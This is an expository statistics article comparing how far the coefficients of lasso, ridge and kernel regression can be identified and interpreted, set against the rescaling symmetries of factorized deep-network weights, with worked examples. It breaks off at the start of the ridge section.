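# Identifiable coefficients in lasso, ridge and kernel models versus factorized weights in deep networks

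## What does it mean for a coefficient to be pinned down?

Linear regression predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of inputs. The weights are called coefficients, and much of the method's appeal is that each coefficient's sign and size seem to describe what its input contributes. When inputs are numerous or overlap, the data alone may not determine the coefficients, so statisticians minimize the prediction error plus a penalty on the coefficients. The lasso penalizes the sum of their absolute values, ridge regression penalizes the sum of their squares, and kernel models extend the ridge penalty from coefficient vectors to functions. Deep neural networks are usually trained with a squared penalty too, called weight decay. But a deep network passes its input through several weight matrices in turn, and the penalty applies to each matrix separately while the output depends on their combined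 effect. So it isn't obvious which numbers in a trained network, if any, can be interpreted the way people interpret regression coefficients.

### The linear model and the usual reading

With $n$ observations and $p$ inputs, the linear model is

$$y = X\beta + \varepsilon.$$

Here $y$ is the vector of $n$ responses, $X$ has one row per observation and one column per input, $\beta$ is the vector of $p$ coefficients, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero. A least squares estimate is a $\beta$ that minimizes $\tfrac12\|y - X\beta\|^2$, half the sum of squared prediction errors.

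A coefficient $\beta_j$ usually means the change in the expected response per unit change in input $j$ with the other inputs fixed, or $\beta_j = \partial\, \mathbb{E}(y\mid x)/\partial x_j$. *On identification in ill-posed linear regression* (Finocchio and Krivobokova, 2025) states that this interpretation requires the linear model to be correct and no inputs to be highly correlated.

The condition "with the other inputs fixed" changes what a coefficient means. In an example from the lecture notes *Interpreting Regressors*, a regression predicts how good hurdlers are from their height and weight, and height gets a positive coefficient. This means that among people of the same weight, the model predicts that the taller, and therefore thinner, ones hurdle better. Since tall people tend to weigh more, the average tall hurdler could still be worse than the average short one.

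In *Regressions are commonly misinterpreted* (2016), Hoaglin objects to saying that the other inputs are "held fixed", because this misdescribes how multiple regression works, and points to the added-variable plot instead. The plot takes the part of $y$ that the other inputs cannot predict linearly and plots it against the part of $x_j$ that they cannot predict linearly. The slope of the line fitted through these points is the least-squares coefficient of $x_j$. The procedure subtracts what the other inputs can predict; it does not hold them fixed. When the inputs overlap more, less of $x_j$ remains after the subtraction, so there is less variation to fit a slope to. If nothing remains, the slope has no definite value.

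### Three claims behind one phrase

Saying that a regression pins down a coefficient can mean that the coefficient is identifiable, that the fitting procedure has only one answer, or that the answer is right. People often confuse these meanings.

A parameter is *identifiable* if two different values of it always give different distributions of the data. For the linear model with given inputs, this means that two allowed coefficient vectors satisfy $X\beta_1 = X\beta_2$ only if $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ (Shao and Deng, 2012, *Estimation in High-Dimensional Linear Models with Deterministic Design Matrices*). Identifiability does not depend on the estimator, and measuring $y$ again at the same inputs cannot make an unidentifiable $\beta$ identifiable.

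Coefficients can easily fail to be pinned down. Suppose a model of a drug trial has an intercept, an indicator for treatment and another for placebo. As *Interpreting Regressors* points out, the coefficients $(0, 1, 2)$ and $(100, -99, -98)$ then make the same predictions, which are a mean of 1 for treated patients and 2 for the placebo group. Shalizi (2024), in *The Truth about Linear Regression*, puts a person's weight in pounds and mass in kilograms into one regression. Pounds are 2.2 times kilograms, so adding 1 to the pounds coefficient and subtracting 2.2 from the kilograms coefficient leaves every prediction unchanged.

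When $X$ is fixed and there are more inputs than observations, the coefficient vector is not identifiable, as Bühlmann (2013) notes in *Statistical significance in high-dimensional linear models*. Shao and Deng observe that if the rows of $X$ are instead random draws from a population, then $\beta = \operatorname{cov}(x)^{-1}\operatorname{cov}(x, y)$, and the population determines $\beta$ for any $n$ and $p$, provided the covariance matrix has an inverse. So whether a regression's coefficients are identifiable can depend on whether the analyst treats the inputs as fixed or random.

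For given inputs $X$, *Double Descent* (Christensen, 2024) splits $\beta$ into the part that lies in the span of the rows of $X$ and the part perpendicular to it. The distribution of $y$ depends only on the part in the span. In a Bayesian analysis, the data therefore don't change the distribution of the perpendicular part given the part in the span.

Having a *unique minimizer* is a different matter. It is a property of the optimization problem

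$$\min_\beta\ \tfrac12\|y - X\beta\|^2 + \lambda P(\beta),$$

where $P$ is the penalty and $\lambda > 0$ sets its strength. Christensen remarks that adding a penalty is typically enough to make the estimate unique. Shalizi describes the move as an appeal to some extra principle, beyond prediction accuracy, that selects one of the infinitely many equally good vectors.

Another sense is *accuracy*, which means that the minimizer lies close to the true $\beta$, or at least has the same support (the same set of nonzero coefficients). This assumes that there is one true $\beta$, and it requires more than good prediction does. According to Bühlmann's summary of proven results about the lasso, the predictions $X\hat\beta$ approach the true means at a slow rate under almost no conditions on $X$, as long as the true coefficients are small enough in total. For $\hat\beta$ itself to be close to $\beta$,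 $X$ must keep sparse coefficient vectors distinguishable. Recovering the support also requires that the nonzero coefficients not be too small and that $X$ satisfy a stronger condition, which Bühlmann considers questionable in practical problems.

### Two identical columns

The smallest example that separates the three claims has two inputs that are copies of each other. Let both columns of $X$ be the same vector $x$, scaled so that $\|x\| = 1$, and let $x^\top y = 3$. Then $X\beta = (\beta_1 + \beta_2)x$, and expanding the square gives

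$$\tfrac12\|y - \beta_1 x - \beta_2 x\|^2 = \tfrac12(3 - \beta_1 - \beta_2)^2 + \tfrac12\left(\|y\|^2 - 9\right).$$

The last term is a constant, so the loss depends on the coefficients only through their sum. Every point on the line $\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 3$ minimizes it, including $(3, 0)$, $(0, 3)$, $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(100, -97)$. The sum is therefore identifiable, but the individual coefficients are not. Treating the inputs as random does not make them identifiable if the two inputs are equal throughout the population.

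Adding an arbitrary penalty, $\lambda(\beta_1 - 7)^2$, to the loss gives exactly one minimizer, $(7, -4)$, for every $\lambda > 0$, because both terms reach their minimum only there. The 7 comes entirely from the penalty. Replacing it with 70 would give $(70, -67)$ and an equally good fit. Standard penalties are better motivated, but any preference they add along the line also comes from the penalty, not the data. In this example, the L2 penalty favors an even split, the L1 penalty leaves a segment of pairs tied, and a squared penalty on two factors per coefficient acts like the L1 penalty.

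In general, no penalty can make the estimate both unique and correct. Suppose the true pair is either $(3, 0)$ or $(0, 3)$. Both give $y$ the same distribution, so any estimate computed from $X$ and $y$ has the same distribution in both cases. The two pairs are $3\sqrt2 \approx 4.24$ apart, so every estimate is at least 2.12 away from one of them. The first pair uses only the first input and the second uses only the second input, so for at least one of them, any procedure finds the right support no more than half the time.

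Theorists of sparse regression usually get around this by assumption. *Finite- and Large- Sample Inference for Model and Coefficients* (2022) follows the convention of defining the true model as the smallest set of inputs that reproduces the true mean response, and assumes that there is only one such set. The assumption fails if the model needs one of two identical columns, since either would work. Whether it holds depends on how the data arose, not on the penalty.

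### Nearly identical columns

Real datasets rarely contain exact copies of an input, but near-copies are common. Finocchio and Krivobokova consider two inputs of unit variance with correlation $\rho$. The coefficients are identifiable for any $\rho < 1$ but not at $\rho = 1$. Yet as $\rho$ approaches 1, different coefficients can give nearly the same predictions. Replacing both coefficients by their average adds a mean squared error of only $(1-\rho)(\beta_1 - \beta_2)^2/2$. With true coefficients $(3, 0)$ and $\rho = 0.99$, this error is 0.045, or half a percent of the signal variance of 9. The coefficients still count as identifiable, because identifiability is a yes-or-no property.

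In *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used real measurements to predict the critical temperature of superconductors from 81 features of their chemical composition. With 810 training examples, the fitted weights varied from one resampled dataset to the next by at least their average size. The weighted mean of the atomic radius had one of the largest weights in the model, but its variance inflation factor was around 10,000. This factor is $1/(1 - R_j^2)$, where $R_j^2$ is the share of feature $j$'s variance that the other features predict. A value of 10,000 means the weight's standard error is about 100 times what it would be if the feature were uncorrelated with the others.

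Twenty times more data removed most of the fluctuation, and the model generalized well, explaining 73.8% of the variance in training and 73.5% in testing. But the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic mass still got weights of opposite sign, even though they correlate strongly with each other and their correlations with the temperature have the same sign. The data now determined the weights fairly precisely, so this second problem is one of interpretation rather than identifiability. The weight on the mean, with the geometric mean fixed, describes a comparison between materials that differ in the first but not the second, and such pairs hardly exist. Ridge regression made the weights less erratic, but Sharma and colleagues warn that the pattern of weights can change drastically with the penalty strength while predictions stay essentially the same.

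### Sizes of vectors and matrices

Penalties measure size, most importantly for vectors by the L1 norm, which is the sum of absolute values, or the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. For example, $(3, -4)$ has L1 norm 7 and L2 norm 5. An L2 penalty normally uses the squared norm, here 25.

A matrix turns the unit circle (or sphere, in higher dimensions) into an ellipse, possibly a flattened one, whose semi-axis lengths are the matrix's *singular values*. The *rank* is the number of nonzero singular values, and the *Frobenius norm* is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007) relate these concepts to vector ones in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*. The Frobenius norm equals the L2 norm of the list of singular values, the *nuclear norm* is that list's L1 norm, and rank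 corresponds to the number of nonzero entries in a vector.

| Matrix | Singular values | Rank | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$ | 4, 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| $\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}$ | 5, 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| $X = (x \;\; x)$ with $\lVert x\rVert = 1$ | $\sqrt2$, 0 | 1 | $\sqrt2$ | $\sqrt2$ |

The top two matrices have the same Frobenius norm, but the one of rank 1 has the smaller nuclear norm. A penalty on the sum of singular values can therefore distinguish them, unlike a penalty on squared entries. The bottom row is the matrix of identical columns, which has two columns but rank 1. If $\beta$ may be any vector, it is identifiable for given inputs exactly when the rank of $X$ equals the number of columns, so it is not identifiable for this matrix.

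### When the parameters are factors

Overlapping inputs are one reason why a parameter can escape the data. Another is the way the model writes its parameters down. Take a model with one input and one coefficient, $w$, but store the coefficient as a product of two factors:

$$w = uv = (cu)(v/c) \quad \text{for any } c \neq 0.$$

With $u = 2$ and $v = 3$, the model computes $6x$. Multiplying $u$ by $c = 10$ and dividing $v$ by $c$ changes the factors to 20 and 0.3, but the model still computes $6x$. A *function-preserving reparameterization* is a change of parameters that leaves the output the same on every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such changes under the name "functional symmetries".

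With identical columns, changing $(\beta_1, \beta_2)$ from $(3, 0)$ to $(0, 3)$ preserves predictions only while the two inputs are equal. One noiseless observation with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ would distinguish the pairs, since one predicts 3 and the other 0. No observation can distinguish the factors $(u, v) = (2, 3)$ from $(20, 0.3)$, because both give $w = 6$ and so make the same prediction on every input. Better data can therefore make $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ identifiable, but not $u$ and $v$, even when the data determine $w$ perfectly. A penalty on the factors does distinguish the two factor pairs, because $u^2 + v^2$ is 13 for the first and 400.09 for the second.

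For matrices, the scalar $c$ becomes any invertible matrix $g$, since $W_2 W_1 = (W_2 g^{-1})(g W_1)$. Nonlinear networks allow less of this freedom, but still some. In a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, one can multiply a layer's weights by a positive number and divide the next layer's by the same number. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) notes that this can substantially change quantities computed from the parameters without changing the function, and that rescaling is only one source of the ambiguity.

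The ambiguity extends to a network's internal activity, which researchers often study for clues to what the network computes. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) built networks with one hidden layer that implement exactly the same function. They measured how similar each network's hidden-layer responses to different inputs were, and found that these patterns of similarity could be nearly uncorrelated between two networks. They also give conditions under which choosing the parameters of smallest norm leaves a single pattern. That uniqueness comes from the selection rule, much as the 7 came from the silly penalty, but this rule is better justified because the parameters it selects weight each hidden feature by its contribution to the function.

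## When does the lasso return one set of coefficients, and are they the right ones?

The lasso estimate is a coefficient vector that minimizes

$$\tfrac12\|y - X\beta\|^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|_1, \qquad \|\beta\|_1 = \sum_j |\beta_j|.$$

The lasso usually sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so people interpret its support, the set of inputs with nonzero coefficients, as a list of the inputs that matter. With continuous inputs this list is almost always unique, but it is correct only under conditions that often fail.

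### Why coefficients become exactly zero

For a single input $x$, scaled so that $\|x\| = 1$, the lasso objective is $\tfrac12(z-\beta)^2 + \lambda|\beta|$ up to a constant, where $z = x^\top y$. For positive $\beta$ its slope is $\beta - z + \lambda$, which is zero at $\beta = z - \lambda$. For negative $\beta$ the slope is zero at $\beta = z + \lambda$. When $|z| \le \lambda$, the first point is not positive and the second is not negative, so the minimum is at $\beta = 0$. With $\lambda = 1$, an input with $z = 3$ gets the coefficient 2, and an input with $z = 0.8$ gets zero.

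The zeros come from the kink in $|\beta|$ at the origin. A small move away from zero lowers the loss at rate $|z|$ and raises the penalty at rate $\lambda$, so it reduces their sum only if $|z| > \lambda$. The squared penalty $\lambda\beta^2$ is flat at the origin, so a small enough move adds almost no penalty. Its minimizer is $z/(1+2\lambda)$, which gives 1 and 0.27 for the same two inputs and is zero only when $z$ is.

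With several inputs, the same reasoning applies to each one, except that the residual $r = y - X\hat\beta$ takes the place of $y$. Let $x_j$ be column $j$ of $X$. A vector $\hat\beta$ solves the lasso problem exactly when

$$x_j^\top r = \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat\beta_j)\ \text{ if } \hat\beta_j \neq 0, \qquad |x_j^\top r| \le \lambda\ \text{ if } \hat\beta_j = 0.$$

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard optimality conditions for this kind of problem. If the columns have the same length, the conditions mean that all inputs in the support have the same absolute correlation with the residual, and no other input has a larger one.

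The L1 penalty has kinks where a coefficient is zero, so it depends on the choice of coordinate axes. Rotating a vector never changes its L2 norm but can change its L1 norm. For example, rotating $(5, 0)$ to $(3, 4)$ keeps the L2 norm at 5 but raises the L1 norm from 5 to 7. Among vectors with the same L2 norm, those on an axis have the smallest L1 norm. Suppose the true coefficients are $(3, 0)$, and an analyst replaces the two inputs by their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$. The model makes the same predictions, but its coefficients are now $(2.12, 2.12)$, and neither is zero. So whether the coefficients are sparse depends on which inputs the model uses. Writing each coefficient as a product of two scalars and penalizing their squares favors the same axes. The group lasso favors setting whole blocks of coefficients to zero, such as all the weights of one neuron.

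### When the solution is unique

If there are more inputs than observations, the columns of $X$ are linearly dependent, so the lasso objective is not strictly convex and could have several minimizers. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, shows that there is either one solution or infinitely many, and works out what the solutions have in common.

All solutions to a given lasso problem have the same fitted values $X\hat\beta$. If two solutions had different fitted values, their average would have a loss strictly below the average of their losses and an L1 norm no larger than the average of their norms, so its objective would be lower than theirs. Equal fitted values mean equal losses, and since the objectives are also equal, the solutions have the same L1 norm when $\lambda > 0$. They also have the same residual $r$, so $x_j^\top r$ is the same for all of them, and by the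 KKT conditions its sign is the sign of any nonzero $\hat\beta_j$. An input's coefficient therefore can't be positive in one lasso solution and negative in another. In least squares, this always happens for some input when the columns are dependent. Lasso solutions can still have different supports.

Tibshirani's condition for a unique solution is that the columns are in *general position*. A flat is a point, line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent, not necessarily through the origin. General position means that for every $k < n$, no $k$-dimensional flat contains more than $k+1$ of the vectors $\pm x_1, \dots, \pm x_p$, not counting a vector together with its own negative. For points ($k=0$), this rules out columns that are equal or opposite. For lines ($k=1$), it rules out a column that is the average of two others.

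To see why this is enough, suppose there are two solutions. Their difference changes no fitted value, so the columns with $|x_j^\top r| = \lambda$ must be linearly dependent. Write $s_j$ for the sign of $x_j^\top r$. Then some column satisfies

$$s_i x_i = \sum_{j \ne i} a_j s_j x_j.$$

Taking the inner product of both sides with $r$ gives $\lambda = \lambda\sum_j a_j$, so the weights $a_j$ sum to 1. The combination therefore lies in the affine span of the vectors it combines, which general position rules out.

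Columns with continuously distributed entries are in general position with probability one, however many inputs there are. If the columns are drawn one at a time, each new column has zero probability of landing on any of the finitely many flats through earlier ones, because a flat of dimension less than $n$ has no volume in $n$-dimensional space. The lasso solution is then unique and has at most $\min(n, p)$ nonzero coefficients. The same result covers other losses, such as that of logistic regression. *On the uniform generic uniqueness of the LASSO estimator* (Chrétien and Darses, 2011) proves uniqueness for every $\lambda$ at once under a different condition on $X$, which continuous inputs also satisfy.

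A unique solution still doesn't make the coefficients identifiable for given inputs when there are more inputs than observations.

General position can fail when inputs are discrete or when someone computes one input from others. Tibshirani built an example with 5 observations and 10 inputs in which $x_4 = (x_2 + x_3)/2$ and $y = -x_1 + x_2 + x_3$. At $\lambda = 1$, two algorithms returned different supports, one with $x_4$ and one without. Linear programming gives the full range of each coefficient over all the solutions:

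| Input | Smallest coefficient | Largest coefficient | Coefficient used to generate $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | −0.89 | −0.89 | −1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0.62 | 1 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |

Adding 1 to the coefficient of $x_4$ and subtracting 0.5 from those of $x_2$ and $x_3$ changes neither the predictions nor, as long as no sign flips, the L1 norm. This shift has to stop when the coefficient of $x_3$ reaches zero. The coefficient of $x_2$ is then still 0.25, so $x_2$ is in every solution even though it is a linear combination of $x_3$ and $x_4$. An analyst who runs one algorithm would not see that other solutions exist, and could equally well report the support as inputs 1, 2 and 3; inputs 1, 2 and 4; or all four.

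### Identical columns and different units

The example of two identical columns with $x^\top y = 3$ also violates general position, because one point contains both columns. With $\lambda = 1$, the objective is

$$\tfrac12(3 - \beta_1 - \beta_2)^2 + |\beta_1| + |\beta_2|$$

plus a constant. If neither coefficient is negative, the penalty equals their sum $s$, and $\tfrac12(3-s)^2 + s$ is smallest at $s = 2$. Coefficients of opposite sign only add to the penalty: $(3, -1)$ has the same sum as $(2, 0)$ but an L1 norm of 4 instead of 2. The solutions are therefore all the nonnegative pairs with sum 2, including $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$.

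The penalty reduces the infinite line of least squares solutions to a segment where neither coefficient is negative. The data alone don't rule out a negative coefficient, because true coefficients of $(4, -1)$ would produce the same data. The second coefficient would then be wrong in every lasso solution. Adding a tiny squared penalty to the lasso, as the elastic net does, would select the pair on the segment with the smallest L2 norm, $(1, 1)$.

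A unique solution can be just as arbitrary. In Shalizi's regression with weight in pounds and mass in kilograms, the two columns are proportional but not equal, so by themselves they are in general position. An effect of $c$ per kilogram requires a coefficient of $c$ on the kilogram column or $c/2.2$ on the pound column. The pound column gives the same predictions with a smaller penalty, so the lasso always gives kilograms a coefficient of zero. If the analyst records mass in grams, its coefficient shrinks to $c/1000$, and the lasso drops the pound column.

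The usual remedy is to divide each column by its standard deviation, so that units no longer matter. In this example, that makes the two columns identical and the solution non-unique. Standardizing works better with ordinary inputs, but it is still a choice about how heavily to penalize each effect, and it can change which coefficients are nonzero. *Guidelines for LASSO and derivatives use under different dependence and scale structures* (2025) therefore uses simulations to compare selection on raw and standardized data.

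### When the support is right

Suppose that the true coefficients are sparse and $y$ contains no noise. Let $S$ be the true support, $X_S$ the matrix of its columns, and $s$ the vector of signs of the true coefficients $\beta_S$. If the lasso finds the right support and signs, the KKT conditions for the inputs in $S$ give

$$\hat\beta_S = \beta_S - \lambda(X_S^\top X_S)^{-1}s, \qquad r = \lambda X_S(X_S^\top X_S)^{-1}s.$$

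So even without noise, the lasso leaves a residual, because it shrinks the coefficients. An irrelevant input $x_j$ stays out only if $|x_j^\top r| \le \lambda$, which means

$$\left|x_j^\top X_S(X_S^\top X_S)^{-1}s\right| \le 1.$$

We can check the *irrepresentable condition* by regressing the irrelevant input on the relevant ones, multiplying each coefficient by the sign of that relevant input's true effect on $y$, and adding the products. The absolute value of the sum must not exceed 1.

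Now let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be uncorrelated, and let $x_3$ have correlation 0.6 with each of them but no effect on $y$. Regressing $x_3$ on the other two gives the coefficients $(0.6, 0.6)$. If the true effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both positive, the total is $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$, and the condition fails. If they have opposite signs, the total is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$, and the condition holds.

Solving the KKT conditions shows what happens in each case. Scale the columns to length 1 and let the true coefficients be $(3, 3, 0)$. For $\lambda$ up to 2.1, the lasso returns

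$$\hat\beta = (3 - 1.43\lambda,\; 3 - 1.43\lambda,\; 0.71\lambda),$$

which is $(1.57, 1.57, 0.71)$ at $\lambda = 1$. For $\lambda$ between 2.1 and 3.6, the irrelevant $x_3$ is the *only* input in the support, and beyond 3.6 all coefficients are zero. No value of $\lambda$ gives the right support. Yet the coefficients are identifiable here, the lasso solution is unique, and there is no noise. With true coefficients $(3, -3, 0)$, the lasso at $\lambda = 1$ returns $(2, -2, 0)$, which has the right support.

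The failure occurs because $x_3$ can stand in for $x_1$ and $x_2$ with a smaller L1 norm. One unit of $x_3$ contains 0.6 units each of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so a coefficient of 1 on $x_3$ adds 1 to the norm, while using $x_1$ and $x_2$ directly would add 1.2. Using $x_3$ therefore lowers the lasso objective when the coefficients needed on $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign, even after accounting for the unrelated variation in $x_3$, but not when they have opposite signs.

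Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, prove that the condition matters just as much with noise. They keep the number of inputs fixed and let the number of observations grow. If the total is below 1 for every irrelevant input, the lasso with a suitable $\lambda$ finds the right support and signs with a probability that approaches 1. Otherwise, the probability does not approach 1, even with the best $\lambda$ for each dataset chosen in hindsight. In their three-input simulation, with 1,000 observations and true coefficients 2 and 3, the irrelevant input entered the model first as $\lambda$ decreased and stayed in.

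Analysts cannot check the condition directly, since it depends on the support and signs they are trying to find. To get a sense of how demanding it is, Zhao and Yu generated 1,000 random correlation matrices for each combination of size and sparsity, and counted how many satisfied it with all true effects positive:

| Share of inputs with an effect | 8 inputs | 32 inputs | 128 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
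| 1/8 | 100% | 83.1% | 43.0% |
| 1/4 | 72.7% | 22.3% | under 1% |
| 1/2 | 33.8% | 1.3% | 0% |

These percentages depend on how one draws the matrices. The condition always holds for some structured designs, such as a sequence of inputs whose correlations decay geometrically with distance. It also holds if every correlation is safely below $1/(2q-1)$ in absolute value, where $q$ is the number of inputs with an effect. But that bound is 0.33 for two such inputs and about 0.05 for ten, and few observational datasets have correlations that low.

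Keeping irrelevant inputs out is only half of the task, because relevant inputs also have to stay in. The formula for $\hat\beta_S$ subtracts $\lambda(X_S^\top X_S)^{-1}s$ from the true coefficients, so a coefficient smaller than its own shrinkage disappears or changes sign. With uncorrelated columns of length 1 and $\lambda = 1$, a true coefficient of 0.8 becomes zero. Lowering $\lambda$ would help, but with noisy data $\lambda$ has to be large enough to exclude inputs that correlate with the noise by chance, and the more inputs there are, the larger the biggest chance correlation. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, combines these requirements. For independent Gaussian inputs, $q$ of which have sufficiently large effects, the lasso needs about

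$$n = 2q\log(p - q) + q + 1$$

observations. In large problems, the probability of recovering the support is close to 1 above this threshold and close to 0 below it. With 10 relevant inputs among 1,000, the formula gives about 149 observations. So the lasso can find the right support with far fewer observations than inputs, as long as the inputs are close to uncorrelated.

The lasso can get the support wrong and still estimate the coefficients well. In the example with $(3, 3, 0)$, the spurious coefficient is $0.71\lambda$, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ the estimate is $(2.86, 2.86, 0.07)$, which is close to the truth but has three nonzero entries instead of two. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) proves more generally that the L2 distance between the estimate and the true coefficients can go to zero even when the irrepresentable condition fails. One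 can then get the support by discarding small coefficients. *On the sign recovery by LASSO, thresholded LASSO and thresholded Basis Pursuit* (2018) analyzes this two-step method. A cutoff of 0.5 would work in the example, but the analyst has to know that no real effect is smaller than that.

### Shrinkage and confidence intervals

The same shrinkage biases the coefficients of inputs that the lasso correctly selects. In the one-input case, a least squares coefficient of 3 becomes 2 at $\lambda = 1$, and averaging over many datasets would not bring it back to 3. This bias makes it hard to compute a confidence interval, a range that would contain the true coefficient in, say, 95% of repeated datasets. It is also hard because the estimates are exactly zero in some datasets and not in others. In *On asymptotically optimal confidence regions and tests for high-dimensional models*, van de Geer,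 Bühlmann and colleagues (2014) add that the distribution of the estimates depends on the unknown coefficients even when there are few inputs.

Their solution, now usually called the *debiased* or desparsified lasso, adds a correction computed from the residual:

$$\hat b = \hat\beta + M X^\top(y - X\hat\beta).$$

By the KKT conditions, $X^\top(y - X\hat\beta)$ records how hard the penalty is pulling on each coefficient. The matrix $M$ approximates an inverse of $X^\top X$ and converts that pull back into a change in the coefficients. Substituting $y = X\beta + \varepsilon$ gives

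$$\hat b - \beta = M X^\top\varepsilon + (I - M X^\top X)(\hat\beta - \beta).$$

The term $MX^\top\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and a variance that one can calculate. The other term is bias. It is a product of two errors, that of $M$ as an inverse and that of the lasso as an estimate, so it can be negligible when both are small. A 95% interval for coefficient $j$ is then

$$\hat b_j \pm 1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{(M X^\top X M^\top)_{jj}},$$

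where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, which in practice also needs an estimate.

If $X^\top X$ has an inverse, $M can be that inverse. The bias term is then zero, and $\hat b$ is the least squares estimate. In the example with true coefficients $(3, 3, 0)$, the lasso at $\lambda = 1$ gives $(1.57, 1.57, 0.71)$, and adding the correction $(1.43, 1.43, -0.71)$ recovers the true coefficients. When there are more inputs than observations, $X^\top X$ has no inverse, so van de Geer and colleagues construct each row of $M$ from a lasso regression of one input on all the others. This approximates the subtraction behind the added-variable plot.

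Debiasing removes the effect of the penalty, but it cannot determine separate coefficients for two identical columns, because the inputs don't distinguish them. All four entries of $X^\top X$ are 1, so multiplying any row of numbers by it gives two equal entries, which cannot match a row of the identity matrix, $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$.

The theorem behind the intervals assumes the inputs are random draws from a population whose covariance matrix is safely invertible, which makes the coefficients identifiable even when $p > n$. It also requires the number of nonzero coefficients to be small compared with $\sqrt n/\log p$, and each input to depend directly on relatively few others. It does not require the irrepresentable condition or a minimum coefficient size. But $\hat b$ generally has no zeros, so although it gives an interval for each coefficient, it does not select inputs.

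Smith (2026), in *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression*, partly replicated the simulation experiments for a closely related version of the method and found that the intervals had reliable coverage. The method of van de Geer and colleagues detected more effects in idealized settings with weak signals, but the related version handled complicated correlations in real data better. The guarantee applies mainly to one coefficient at a time. When the data have heavy tails, *Debiasing the Lasso under Weaker Tail Assumptions* (2026) extends it to a fixed number of coefficients and shows that it can't be extended much further.

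Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, object that the debiased interval often doesn't contain the lasso estimate it accompanies. For example, with one input, $x^\top y = 3$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, the lasso estimate at $\lambda = 1$ is 2, but the debiased interval runs from 2.41 to 3.59. They propose intervals that contain the true value for the stated share of coefficients on average, though not at that rate for each coefficient separately. Neither kind of interval is wrong, but someone who publishes the lasso estimate with the debiased interval is reporting two different estimators.

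### How stable the selection is

Many analysts simply let the lasso select inputs, refit the model to those inputs without a penalty, and report the usual standard errors as if they had chosen the inputs in advance. In *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection*, Schemet, Groll and Friedrich-Welz (2026) tested how much this understates the uncertainty in Cox regression, which uses a weighted sum of inputs to predict the rate at which an event occurs over time.

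Schemet and colleagues ran the lasso on the activity of 70 genes in 144 breast cancer patients, 48 of whom had the event, and it selected four genes. They then simulated 500 new datasets from the refitted four-gene model and ran the lasso on each with the same $\lambda$. It selected exactly those four genes in only three of the 500 datasets (0.6%). The most stable gene, PRC1, was selected in 78.4% of the datasets, and another, QSCN6L1, in 48.6%. Only the four genes had an effect in the simulated data, so the lasso almost never recovered the true support, even though the data came from a model based on its own selection.

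In separate simulations with known coefficients, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only 68% of the time on average when they treated the selected inputs as fixed. Repeating the selection inside each simulated dataset raised this to 89% but made the intervals about 43% wider. No theory yet guarantees that this fix works, and coverage still varied between coefficients.

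In a setting with 50 uncorrelated inputs, four of which had an effect, the average number of irrelevant inputs the lasso selected rose from 6.4 with 75 observations to 11.1 with 600. A likely cause is that the study chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which tries several values and keeps the one that best predicts held-out data. A small $\lambda$ tends to predict better because it shrinks the real effects less, but it also selects inputs that correlate with the noise. Correlation between the inputs does not explain the increase, since uncorrelated inputs satisfy the irrepresentable condition.

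Correlated inputs also make the lasso's selection unstable, because small differences between samples determine which of several near-substitutes it picks. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) tries to reduce this instability by penalizing inputs unequally, using a ranking of their predictive power that adjusts for correlation. This can make the selection more repeatable, but a repeatable selection can still be wrong, as in the noise-free example with $x_3$, where the lasso would make the same mistake every time.

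### Unmeasured inputs and causal effects

All of these results assume a fixed list of candidate inputs. Changing the list can change the true coefficients, even without a penalty. In an example by Schemet and colleagues, an input's coefficient is 0.8 when the model includes a second relevant input and about 0.947 when it does not.

The effect can be much larger. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ each cause $y$ with a coefficient of 3, and that they also cause $x_3$, which has correlation 0.6 with each and no effect on $y$. If nobody measures $x_2$, the best linear prediction of $y$ from the remaining inputs is

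$$1.31\,x_1 + 2.81\,x_3.$$

With enough data, least squares would find these coefficients, and so would the debiased lasso, with narrow confidence intervals. They are identifiable and uniquely minimize the prediction error, so they are the right coefficients for predicting $y$ from $x_1$ and $x_3$. But raising $x_3$ by one unit in an experiment would not change $y$, even though the coefficient on $x_3$ is 2.81.

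## What do ridge and kernel models pin down?

Ridge regression penalizes squared coefficients instead of absolute values. With a factor of ½ that simplifies the algebra, its objective is

$$\tfrac12\|y - X\beta\|^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\beta\|^2.$$

The ridge objective always has exactly one minimizer, even with identical columns. But this uniqueness comes from the penalty, and when there are more inputs than observations, the minimizer estimates a different vector from $\beta$. Kernel models apply the same kind of penalty to functions. They have a unique fitted function but usually no coefficients on the inputs.

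### One minimizer for every set of inputs

At the minimum the gradient is zero, so $-X^\top(y - X\beta) + \lambda\beta = 0$. Solving for $\beta$ gives

$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

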